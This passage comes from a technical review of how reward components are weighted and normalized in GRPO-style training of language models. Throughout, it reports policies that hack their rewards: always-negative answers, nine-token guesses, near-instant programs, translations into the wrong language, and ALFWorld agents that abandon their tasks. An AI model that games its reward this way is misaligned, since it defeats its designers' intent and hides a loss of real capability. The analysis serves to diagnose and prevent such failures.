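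The brevity result is harder to interpret because the model's starting score was low. Before training, Qwen3-4B used 497 of its 512 tokens on average, so the limit probably cut off many responses before they reached an answer. After training on the plain sum, the model's pass@4 was about a third of what correctness training achieved, but nearly three times its starting score. If reward hacking means falling below the base model, the negative-answer run and the programming runs qualify, but this run doesn't.

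For programming, Li and colleagues used 3,741 training problems and 185 test problems, each with an extra large input that makes running time matter. One auxiliary component rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. A stricter one rewarded programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

| Training reward | Pass@4, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@4, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.176 | 0.459 |
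| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Correctness plus under 60 ms | 0.096 | 0.350 |
| Correctness plus under 3 ms | 0.000 | 0.108 |

Before any training, 64% of the smaller model's programs and 30% of the larger model's already exited in 3 milliseconds, so the policies didn't have to discover this shortcut.

The negative answers and the 3-millisecond programs are clear failures of the objective. A policy that always answers with a negative number earns at least one point every time, and Qwen3-4B averaged 1.034 points out of 2 at the end of training. The policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.542 under the same sum. A policy that didn't use the shortcut would need to solve nearly every problem to score higher than one that did.

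Brevity is harder to classify. By the plain sum, the collapsed Qwen3-4B earned 1.207 points. The policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.702, and a policy that Li and colleagues trained with the brevity point given only for correct answers would have earned 1.143. That ranking points to a fault in the objective, but the collapsed policy's nine-token guess was probably not the best answer even to the plain sum. Of the responses from Li and colleagues' policy, 33.2% were both short and correct. If it had kept those and ended every longer response with a quick guess before the 200th token, it would have earned at least 1.332. Nobody trained such a policy, but the model seems to have had the necessary skills.

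### When training misses the better policy

The minimum rule provides firmer evidence that the training path can cause the collapse. It gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the collapsed Qwen3-4B scored only 0.205 in the brevity setting. The policy with 33.2% short and correct responses would have scored 0.332. A plausible explanation is that guessing was the quickest way to improve. At the start, 0.3% of the model's responses were both short and correct, whereas a bare guess was right about one time in five. Once all the responses were nine tokens long, training had no worked solutions left to reinforce.

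In the negative-answer setting, the minimum rule has a different weakness. It gives no reward for a correct positive answer, so on about 95% of the problems the reward does nothing to preserve accuracy. On the smaller model this only slowed progress, and the final pass@4 was 0.387.

Under the constrained rule, once more than half of the responses earned the brevity point, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the policy then trained on correctness alone. This didn't undo the effect of the brevity reward in the time available. The policy had already learned to give short answers and ended at a pass@4 of 0.222, whereas the original Qwen3-4B reached 0.634 when trained on correctness alone.

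A run with a weighted sum supports the same conclusion. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, training ended in nine-token guesses that earned 0.28, although a policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47 under the same weights. However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have increased the influence of the smaller weight in that run.

Yuan and colleagues call this kind of trap *shortcut lock-in*. Their evidence comes from the mathematics run in which accuracy fell between steps 35 and 40 while the total reward rose. Over those five steps, the combined format and length scores rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Responses also became much shorter, although the length component gave full marks up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so a fairly long correct solution could still earn all three points.

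In their account, the policy first learns to close its tags and stay within the length limit, because those scores respond quickly. Wrong answers with good format and length then make up most of the samples, and fewer groups contain a correct answer to learn from. If every response had the same chance of being right, the fall in accuracy from 0.258 to 0.090 would cut the share of groups of eight with at least one correct answer from 91% to 53%.

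Even when correct responses become rare, each one can still produce a strong signal. If one response in eight is correct and the other seven are wrong but get full marks for format and length, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size. This should help the policy recover if it still attempts real solutions, but if the correct response was a lucky guess, the update reinforces guessing.

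Yuan and colleagues' other results support a path-level explanation. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with weights that changed during training, and one such policy scored higher on the average of all three components:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Sum out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
| Weights that followed recent improvement | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 2.42 |

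So training with fixed weights missed a policy that scored higher on the same weighted sum. The choice of algorithm also mattered. With the same three components and the same equal weights, PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate expected rewards, gave an average accuracy of 54.3%, close to the level before training.

The gap was wider when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations. On the ELI5 set of open-ended questions, equal weights raised the citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 out of 100 but lowered correctness from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised them to 77.0 and 65.3. In one example of the failure, the question asks for a person's name, and the retrieved text gives it as Rob Davies. The response cites that text and describes the Department of Trade and Industry but never names him.

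The policy in the mathematics run may not have been permanently trapped. Yuan and colleagues report single runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. The finished policy also solved 72.0% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 86.4% before training, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy stuck at 9%. Either accuracy partly recovered after step 40, or the training problems were much harder than the test problems.

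An older theory also predicts that recovery is possible but slow. *Ray Interference* (2019) studied reinforcement learning agents with several objectives and identified two problems. The objectives push the same parameters in conflicting directions, and a changing policy changes the data it learns from. Each problem does some harm alone, but together they lead learning into plateaus that take a long time to escape. This can happen even in a linear model whose actions share a single parameter. The paper adds that such plateaus are far from universal.

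Even a mild length penalty can cause collapse. *OrderGrad* (2026) trained a baseline model with GRPO on correctness minus 0.2 × L/3,072, where L is the number of tokens in the response. A 1,500-token attempt loses about 0.1 to the penalty, so it is worth making whenever it has more than a 10% chance of success. Giving up might earn more reward on the hardest problems, but not on all the others. The policy nevertheless collapsed into very short outputs and performed poorly.

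*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested still smaller penalties. Correct answers earned a bonus for brevity with a weight of 0.3, and wrong answers lost reward for length with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every run with a penalty above zero collapsed if training went on long enough. Larger penalties tended to shorten responses faster but didn't always bring collapse sooner, which the paper attributes to early fluctuations in training. If that is right, the early course of training affects at least when a run collapses.

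The paper also counts a collapse as lasting when accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps while average reasoning length is below a set threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500. The five-step drop that Yuan and colleagues reported is too short to meet this test, though it may be the start of a lasting collapse.

### Runs that recover or never dip

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a run that began similarly but ended much better. They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps. The reward was one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They compared ordinary GRPO with their method, GDPO, which standardizes the reward components separately before adding them. Under both methods, the length score was close to its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness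 dipped as the length score rose. Correctness then recovered, though further under GDPO.

After about step 400, correctness under GRPO began to decline again, and the longest responses grew longer. The run ended too soon to show whether this decline would last. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the final GRPO model scored 51.8%, about the same as the original model's 51.7%, while the GDPO model scored 55.0%. On AIME, the hardest competition in the set, the GRPO model scored 6.7 points lower than the original, which had exceeded the length limit in 91.5% of its responses.

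All three groups also trained a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and equal reward weights, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ so much.

| | Li and colleagues, brevity | Yuan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length score | under 200 tokens | up to 2,800 tokens | up to 4,000 tokens |
| Longest response allowed in training | 512 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
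| Format component | no | yes | no |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Accuracy | 20.7%, against 50.3% with correctness alone | 86.4% before, 72.0% after (MATH-500) | 94.6% before, 93.9% after (MATH) |

The first and last columns differ most obviously in how much room they leave for a correct answer. Li and colleagues' model still averaged 310 tokens after training on correctness alone, so a 200-token limit rules out many of its usual responses. A 4,000-token limit leaves room for a shorter but complete solution. In the two-component model, compatibility is high at that limit, and a policy that solves most problems within it earns more reward than one that guesses.

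A tight token limit can't fully explain the collapse, because Yuan and colleagues allowed 2,800 tokens and accuracy still fell. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, was ten times higher than in the other two studies. A policy that changes faster may stop producing long solutions before it learns to shorten them. The model also had to close two sets of tags within 3,000 tokens, so a solution cut off at that limit lost both the format point and the length point.

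Liu and colleagues had other safeguards against crowding out. They sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 8. At an accuracy of 9%, that would raise the chance of at least one correct response from 53% to 78%, if each response were equally likely to be right. They also replaced groups in which every response had the same total. Their weak penalty for drifting from the original model, with a strength of 0.0005, probably helped less. Li and colleagues' policies still collapsed with a similar penalty at a strength of 0.01, and barely learned at a strength of 1. No experiment has changed the length limit, learning rate and group size one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

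In some experiments, correctness never falls much. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools, with one reward component for making the right call and another for format. Averaged over five GRPO runs, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 30.2% and correct formatting from 4.7% to 76.3%. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3 and gave partial credit, while format was worth at most one point, so correctness, the harder component, had much more influence than in the mathematics runs.

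Components that measure nearly the same thing can also rise together. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are strongly correlated. With equal weights, the three scores rose by about 23, 22 and 18 points out of 100. This shows that the scores didn't trade off against each other, but it is weaker evidence of how good the responses were, because the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the test scores.

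A small open experiment with correctness and format rewards found no collapse either. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format. Over 100 steps, well-formatted responses rose from 39.0% to 83.8%. Accuracy fell from 25.8% to 22.3% by step 20, then rose to 32.5%. When format was the only reward, accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, so the correctness component seems to have prevented a similar loss. The modest gain in accuracy is uncertain because the experiment used only one random seed and 50 test problems. The experiment also had no length component, and a model can wrap its answer in tags without giving up its reasoning.

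Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on correctness and brevity, using a plain sum of the two scores in one run and passing each score through a curve before adding them in another. When both components are pass/fail, these two rules give every response the same advantage. Yet the second run collapsed to bare answers of fewer than ten tokens, with accuracy below 30%. The plain-sum run kept accuracy of at least 55% by reasoning within the 128-token limit, although training on correctness alone would have given 76.6%. Since the model, data and advantages were the same, the difference must have come from randomness in training.

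In runs with their largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, neither an early collapse nor a long healthy period predicted the final result. With a brevity point for responses under 512 tokens, the median response length soon fell from 586 tokens to 9, then rebounded and kept fluctuating. Final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when only correctness was rewarded. With the point for negative answers, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run for most of training, then dropped to 4.4%.

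## How does normalization change what each component counts for?

Li and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1, but the policy still ended up giving nine-token guesses. The designer's weights apply to scores, which are then normalized to produce the advantages the policy learns from. Normalization can make a weight of 0.01 act like a weight of 1. A component's effective weight is its influence on the update after normalization.

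### Three normalization rules

For one group of responses to a prompt, let d be a response's score on a component minus the group's mean score, and let σ be that component's standard deviation within the group. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the weighted total. Three rules are in common use:

- GRPO normalizes the sum: A = (w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ) / σ_R
- Dr. GRPO, a variant, only subtracts the mean: A = w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ
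- MO-GRPO and GDPO normalize each component before adding: A = w₁d₁/σ₁ + … + wₖdₖ/σₖ

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) adds the standardized scores with equal weights. GDPO (Liu and colleagues) multiplies each standardized score by the designer's weight. The weight has to be applied after standardizing, because multiplying a score by 0.01 beforehand has no effect. GDPO then standardizes the advantages again over the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of components. Without this step, some GDPO runs failed to converge.

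| Rule | Value of one extra point on a component | Typical size of the component's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize the sum | w/σ_R | wσ/σ_R |
| Subtract the mean only | w | wσ |
| Normalize each component | w/σ | w |

The middle column gives the exchange rate between components. Within a group, GRPO and mean-only normalization keep the rate the designer set. If correctness has a weight of 1 and format 0.5, two points of format offset one point of correctness. Separate normalization replaces this rate with one that depends on how much each score varies in the group, but it also makes each component's typical contribution proportional to its weight (last column). Under the other two rules, a component that varies more contributes more.

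### How a small weight can count in full

GRPO preserves the relative weights of the reward components within a group, but it scales each group by that group's own standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, and four of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.01, the short responses get 0.01 and the long ones get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a weight of 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the weight cancels out and the advantages are again +1 and −1.

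In another group, four responses are right and four are wrong, and half of each are short. The standard deviation of the totals is now about 0.5, almost all of it due to correctness. The table shows how much more advantage a short response gets than an equally correct long one when the brevity weight is 0.01.

| Rule | All eight wrong | Four right, four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize the sum | 2.00 | 0.02 |
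| Subtract the mean only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normalize each component | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under GRPO, brevity counts a hundred times as much when every answer in a group is wrong. Such groups are common on hard problems. They probably made up most of the early groups in Li and colleagues' run, because Qwen3-4B rarely found a right answer before training. In those groups, the brevity weight of 0.1 would have acted like a weight of 1.

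A divisor shared by the whole batch, such as the one Mistral used, avoids this problem because it scales all groups equally. Another option is to leave out groups whose rewards vary little. *RAGEN-2* sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and found that the lowest-variance prompts could still produce sizeable gradients with almost no useful signal. Training only on the higher-variance prompts improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming tasks.

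### Why the most variable component dominates

Ichihara and colleagues measured a component's influence by the correlation between its score and the advantage. If each score already includes its weight, this correlation under GRPO is

(σᵢ² + the sum of component i's covariances with the others) / (σᵢσ_R)

For uncorrelated components, the correlation between a component's score and the advantage is σᵢ/σ_R, the component's standard deviation divided by that of the summed reward. Mean-only normalization gives the same result, because dividing every advantage by one number doesn't change a correlation. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each score separately before summing makes both correlations 0.71, or 1/√K for K = 2 components. These formulas hold for very large groups, and the correlations in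 smaller groups vary around the values they give.

The first MO-GRPO experiment used a choice among 50 actions. Each action had a hidden value, and three rewards gave that value plus noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. MO-GRPO improved all three rewards, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy ones slowly or not at all. This setup suits separate normalization especially well because the least variable reward is the most informative. It also involves no real trade-off, since all three rewards favour the same action on average.

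In the translation experiments, Ichihara and colleagues rewarded small language models for accuracy and readability, using automatic scores for both. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores in the training runs shown, and GRPO raised readability at the expense of accuracy. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to answer in simple English instead of Japanese, which earned 0.99 for readability. The table shows the same model's results when translating from English into Chinese. Win rates are against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. For the last two columns, the researchers added a large penalty to the readability score of any output that wasn't in Chinese.

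| Training | Not in Chinese | Win rate | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO made a large difference while the readability score was flawed, and a small one after the penalty fixed the score. The main fault was therefore in the score itself, and normalization limited how far the policy exploited it.

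Standardizing within each group may not be necessary either. Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each component's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed. The policy didn't hack its reward, and it did almost as well as with MO-GRPO. Dividing by a fixed number is the same as choosing a weight, so the benefit probably came in large part from putting the two scores on a comparable scale.

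Equal influence can also stop learning when components conflict. In an instruction-following experiment, one component was a reward model's quality score, which tends to favour long responses, and the other rewarded closeness to a reference length. Dr. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.90 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.34, while MO-GRPO left them at 5.28 and 0.42. For two components with a correlation of ρ, separate normalization gives each a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, which approaches zero as ρ approaches −1. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying near the original model as the right outcome here, but a designer who cared more about quality would disagree. Equal influence also does not guarantee that the primary component is preserved, since Li and colleagues' policies collapsed under MO-GRPO too.

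### What separate normalization can tell apart

Liu and colleagues start from a different weakness of GRPO, which is that it can give the same advantages to groups with different rewards. Suppose a reward has two pass/fail components and each group has two responses. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, although the better response passed one check in the first group and two in the second. GDPO gives ±1 in the first group and ±2 in the second, before the batch step. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 because they calculate the standard deviation with n − 1.) Mean-only normalization also distinguishes the two groups, giving ±0.5 in the first and ±1 in the second.

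Of the rules compared, GDPO can produce the most distinct sets of advantages. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for image captions. It proves that normalizing each component separately, unlike GRPO, can distinguish sets of scores with the same total. The paper's method improved captions on several benchmarks, but it also included new reward components and a length rule.

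Separate normalization can distinguish more profiles, but it may still not rank the right one higher. For fixed standard deviations, it is also a weighted sum, so it creates ties of its own. In the earlier group of four math responses, a right answer without tags and a wrong answer with tags both had an advantage of +0.23. Separate normalization still gives them equal advantages, now +0.58, because two of the four responses passed each check. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can separate three responses that earn one point each, two for the first component and one for the second. With equal weights it can't, because the two sets of standardized scores are opposites and cancel.

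Separate normalization breaks a tie in favour of whichever component varies less, and that may be the wrong one. Suppose seven of eight responses pass the format check. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the single failure gets −2.65 and each pass gets +0.38. If half of the answers are right, correctness contributes +1 or −1. With equal weights, the advantages are then

- right answer, failed format: 1 − 2.65 = −1.65
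- wrong answer, passed format: −1 + 0.38 = −0.62

Both responses have a total of 1, so GRPO would treat them alike, but GDPO discourages the one with the right answer much more strongly than the other. The same normalization favors correctness when right answers are rare. If one response in a group of G differs on a component and the rest all score the same, its normalized score is √(G − 1) above or below zero, or 3.87 for a group of 16. A component stops contributing only when every response in the group has the same score on it.

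Separate normalization also reduces an easy component's early advantage but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with pass rates of 50% and 5%, format initially improves 5.3 times as fast as correctness under mean-only normalization. Separate normalization makes the speed proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance, which lowers the ratio to 2.3 in very large groups. In groups of eight, the ratio falls only to about 4, because most of those groups contain no right answer. This fits Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, in which the length score rose first under both GRPO and GDPO.

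### Tool calling, and a format the model never learned

In the tool-calling experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues compared all three rules. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per question, and averaged five runs of each method. The correctness score measured how closely the tool name, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference call.

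| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3B version of the model, GDPO scored 40.9% for accuracy and 82.2% for format, modestly above GRPO's 39.2% and 81.6%. The 0% in the third row is more striking, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training.

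The scale of the scores probably contributed, since a response could gain up to six points from a better call and only one from a better layout. But GRPO weighs the two components the same way within each group, and the policy still learned the format under GRPO, so the difference must lie in how much each group counts. When four tool calls are about equally good, only format separates the responses. GRPO scales that difference up to match those in other groups, while mean-only normalization leaves it small compared with the correctness differences there. Well-formatted responses were also scarce at first. At a rate of 4.7%, only about 18% of groups of four would contain at least one, and if the rate fell to zero early on, there would have been no well-formatted responses left to reinforce.

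### The dark room experiments

If that explanation is right, amplifying small differences helped the tool-calling model. The same amplification ruined the agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which trained them on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing for failing. At every step it also predicted a few facts about what it would observe next, such as its location, and received 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so they can't be worth more than 0.1 in total. An agent that gave up a success to predict better would lose 10 points and gain at most 0.1, so the summed objective can't explain a collapse.

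The collapse still happened. The training software treated every step of the four attempts at a task as a separate sample and standardized up to 200 step rewards together. When all four attempts failed, the rewards differed only because of the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the rewards' tiny standard deviation produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

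Wang's analysis of these groups follows the same lines as the example of eight wrong answers. If λ is the coefficient of the prediction reward and s is its sum before multiplying by λ, then

A = λ(s − mean s) / (λσ_s) = (s − mean s) / σ_s

as long as prediction varies much more than the penalty does. Wang tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1 in all three runs, with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

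Three sizes of Qwen3 collapsed in this way. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.4% success at training step 25, began to decline around step 45 and was at zero by step 85. By the end, it predicted perfectly but used all 50 steps available to it and completed no tasks. The study is named after an old puzzle about why agents that try to minimize surprise don't simply stay in a dark room.

The next table compares interventions on the 4-billion-parameter model. The first results column shows the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the second shows the result of a final test on 140 games.

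| Prediction reward | Normalization | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | Mean only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Yes | GRPO, without groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Yes | Each component separately, first run | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Yes | Each component separately, second run | 42.2% | 32.1% |

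Changing only the normalization raised the agent's success rate from near zero to slightly above the ordinary baseline. Mean-only training did at least as well without the prediction reward, so that reward added no measurable benefit. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse, which supports the explanation that the damage begins in those groups.

Comparisons with other algorithms support the same conclusion. Among PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and GiGPO, only GiGPO divides by a standard deviation taken within the group, and only GiGPO collapsed with the same prediction reward. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs of one model family, and Wang didn't record how much of each group's spread came from prediction. Still, the gap between 1% and 52% is hard to attribute to chance.

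Amplification alone wasn't enough to cause the complete collapse; the agent also had to be able to earn the amplified reward. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agent couldn't influence, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero. When Wang removed the amplification from a collapsed run by switching it to mean-only normalization, success stayed at zero at all 11 later checks. The estimator-level fault had become a path-level one, because the estimator had pushed the policy into a state from which ordinary training couldn't recover it.

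### Normalizing by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's weighted sum and replace its divisor. They start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its components, so a component with a large scale can dominate it. CorrGRPO adds up correlations instead:

A = (w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

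The sum includes each component's correlation with itself, which is 1 if the component varies and is set to 0 if it doesn't. The divisor is √K for K uncorrelated components and K for perfectly correlated ones, so advantages shrink when the components all measure much the same thing.

Hu and colleagues show that, within any one group, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a positive constant. The exchange rate between components therefore stays the same, and only the influence of each prompt changes. That change is enough to keep the brevity weight from cancelling. When all eight answers are wrong, only brevity varies, so the divisor is 1 and a brevity weight of 0.01 gives a short response an advantage only 0.01 higher than a long one. In the group with four right answers, the difference is 0.007. In these examples, CorrGRPO behaves much more like mean-only normalization than like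 GRPO. Strong negative correlations may be a weak point, because they shrink the divisor and so enlarge the advantages. Two components with a correlation of −0.9 have a divisor of only 0.45.

For programming, Hu and colleagues combined seven components, including valid syntax, passing all tests and running speed. The table shows the average share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder models solved on four benchmarks.

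| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO has a clear advantage over GRPO only at the largest size. On the benchmark that matches the training data, the 7B model solved 24.1% of problems after CorrGRPO and 15.8% after GRPO, even though fewer of the CorrGRPO model's programs ran without errors. The main comparison leaves out mean-only normalization, the natural baseline because it and CorrGRPO treat small weights so similarly. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from using correlations and how much from no longer dividing by the spread of the total reward.

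MO-GRPO and GDPO also overcount correlated components. If a designer splits the format reward into three checks that always agree, separate normalization gives each check full influence, so format counts three times. Hu and colleagues describe another method, RDPO, that transforms the component scores to remove this overlap before adding them.

### One practitioner's failed runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames correlation for four failed attempts at separate normalization. He was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward covered the answer's overlap with the correct one, support from the retrieved text, search cost, redundancy and unwanted actions. None of the four runs, which he labels G1 to G4, did better than his earlier model:

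| Run | Components normalized separately | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five original components | Failed |
| G2 | Measures of search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
| G3 | Strategy measures that depended on correctness | No learning; ran out of memory around step 213 |
| G4 | A budgeted measure of each action's usefulness | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma argues that an agent that searches well also finds better support and incurs higher costs, so the separately normalized components conflict. A simpler possibility is that the other components dilute correctness. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted components, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, so the other four determine most of the update.

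We can't tell from the runs which explanation is right. Verma changed the components as well as the normalization, one run stopped for lack of memory, and he lists no measured best result for G1 or G2. The successful model also made its auxiliary rewards depend on correctness and used a method to keep its outputs varied, which could explain its lead. Like Liu and colleagues, Verma calls his method GDPO. He says it is his own and not theirs, but elsewhere he describes it as a published method. He advises protecting correctness first and normalizing an auxiliary component only if its variance overwhelms the main reward.

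### Why the studies favour different rules

Ichihara and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang each compared all three rules, and they reached different conclusions because their rewards differed. A component's standard deviation doesn't show whether the designer cares about it. In the translation task, accuracy varied less than readability and needed more influence. In tool calling, format had a small range and few early successes, and also needed more influence. Normalizing each component separately helped in both cases. But in ALFWorld, the component with the small range was a bonus the designer deliberately made tiny.

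Mean-only normalization works well when the raw scores already reflect the designer's priorities, as in Wang's reward, which gave 10 points for success and at most 0.1 for prediction. The raw scores in the tool-calling reward did not reflect its designer's priorities if the designer wanted the policy to learn the format at all.

This difference may also explain why separate normalization did worse than mean-only normalization in ALFWorld, even though its prediction advantages were smaller, at about 0.07 compared with 0.10. Separate normalization also shrinks the success component, because it divides a score worth 10 points by its own standard deviation. With success standardized to a typical size of 1 and prediction to 0.1, the intended ratio of at least 100 to 1 falls to about 10 to 1. When every attempt in a group fails, success contributes nothing, but the prediction reward still pushes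 the policy at its full standardized size.

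## Can weights or conditions restore the intended priority?

A designer who considers correctness most important can give it more weight than the other components, either by fixing the weights in advance or by letting a formula change them during training. The designer can also make the other rewards conditional, so that a short or well-formatted response earns its bonus only if the answer is right. Each of these three approaches has prevented a collapse in some experiment, but fixed weights have been the least reliable.

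### Fixed weights

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with a weight of 1 on correctness and 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 on staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of the model's responses to AIME problems were over the limit. Training with equal weights cut that share to 2.1% under GRPO and 0.2% under GDPO. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed these figures by at most 1.3 percentage points. Responses over the limit became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25, under both methods on AIME but only under GDPO on MATH.

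Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap between the weights must be large enough to offset the gap in difficulty. The arithmetic of the sum suggests why halving a weight can change almost nothing, with the effect appearing only when the weight is lowered further. If the length weight is w, a response over the limit loses w points, so going over raises the expected reward only if the extra tokens increase the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At w = 0.5, that requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points, which few problems are likely to offer. At w = 0.25, the gain only has to exceed 25 points, which is possible on more problems.

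Li and colleagues ran a similar sweep on Qwen3-1.7B, varying the weight of the auxiliary component that rewards negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost 100% negative answers and accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B almost completely avoided the negative-answer shortcut, unlike the smaller model, but it still collapsed when the auxiliary component was brevity.

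| Model and auxiliary component | Pass@4, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Pass@4, correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 0.202 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers | 0.040 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 0.213 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers | 0.616 | 0.634 |

Li and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the auxiliary component out of a random half of the groups. With negative answers, Qwen3-4B kept 97% of the accuracy it reached when rewarded for correctness alone, while Qwen3-1.7B kept 9%.

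The difference between the two models may be due to timing. At the start, fewer than 1% of either model's answers were negative, so only about one in twenty groups of eight contained a negative answer. The larger model learns to solve more of the problems, and once most groups contain a right answer, an auxiliary weight of 0.1 counts as 0.1. The smaller model leaves more groups without a right answer, and in those groups GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the shortcut its full effect.

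Yuan and colleagues tried a milder bias on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Average accuracy was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 45.9% after training with the new weights, so doubling the relative weight of accuracy recovered less than half of the loss.

### Why one weight can't suit every prompt

The two-action model of Li and colleagues shows how the safe weight depends on difficulty. Suppose that no response can earn both points. A guess then earns the auxiliary weight w_A every time, and a worked solution earns the primary weight w_P with probability ρ. The worked solution has the higher average reward only if

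w_A / w_P < ρ

With mean-only normalization, this ratio determines which action the policy learns. A ratio of 0.1 is safe on a problem the model solves half the time but unsafe on one it solves 5% of the time. A single weight for the whole dataset would have to suit the hardest problem.

Under GRPO the limit also depends on the starting policy. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe ratio by enumerating every possible group of eight responses. In the table, one policy starts with 85% worked solutions and 5% guesses, and the other with 10% worked solutions and 60% guesses.

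| Success rate ρ | Mean only | GRPO, mostly worked solutions | GRPO, mostly guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe, while 0 means guessing won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001.

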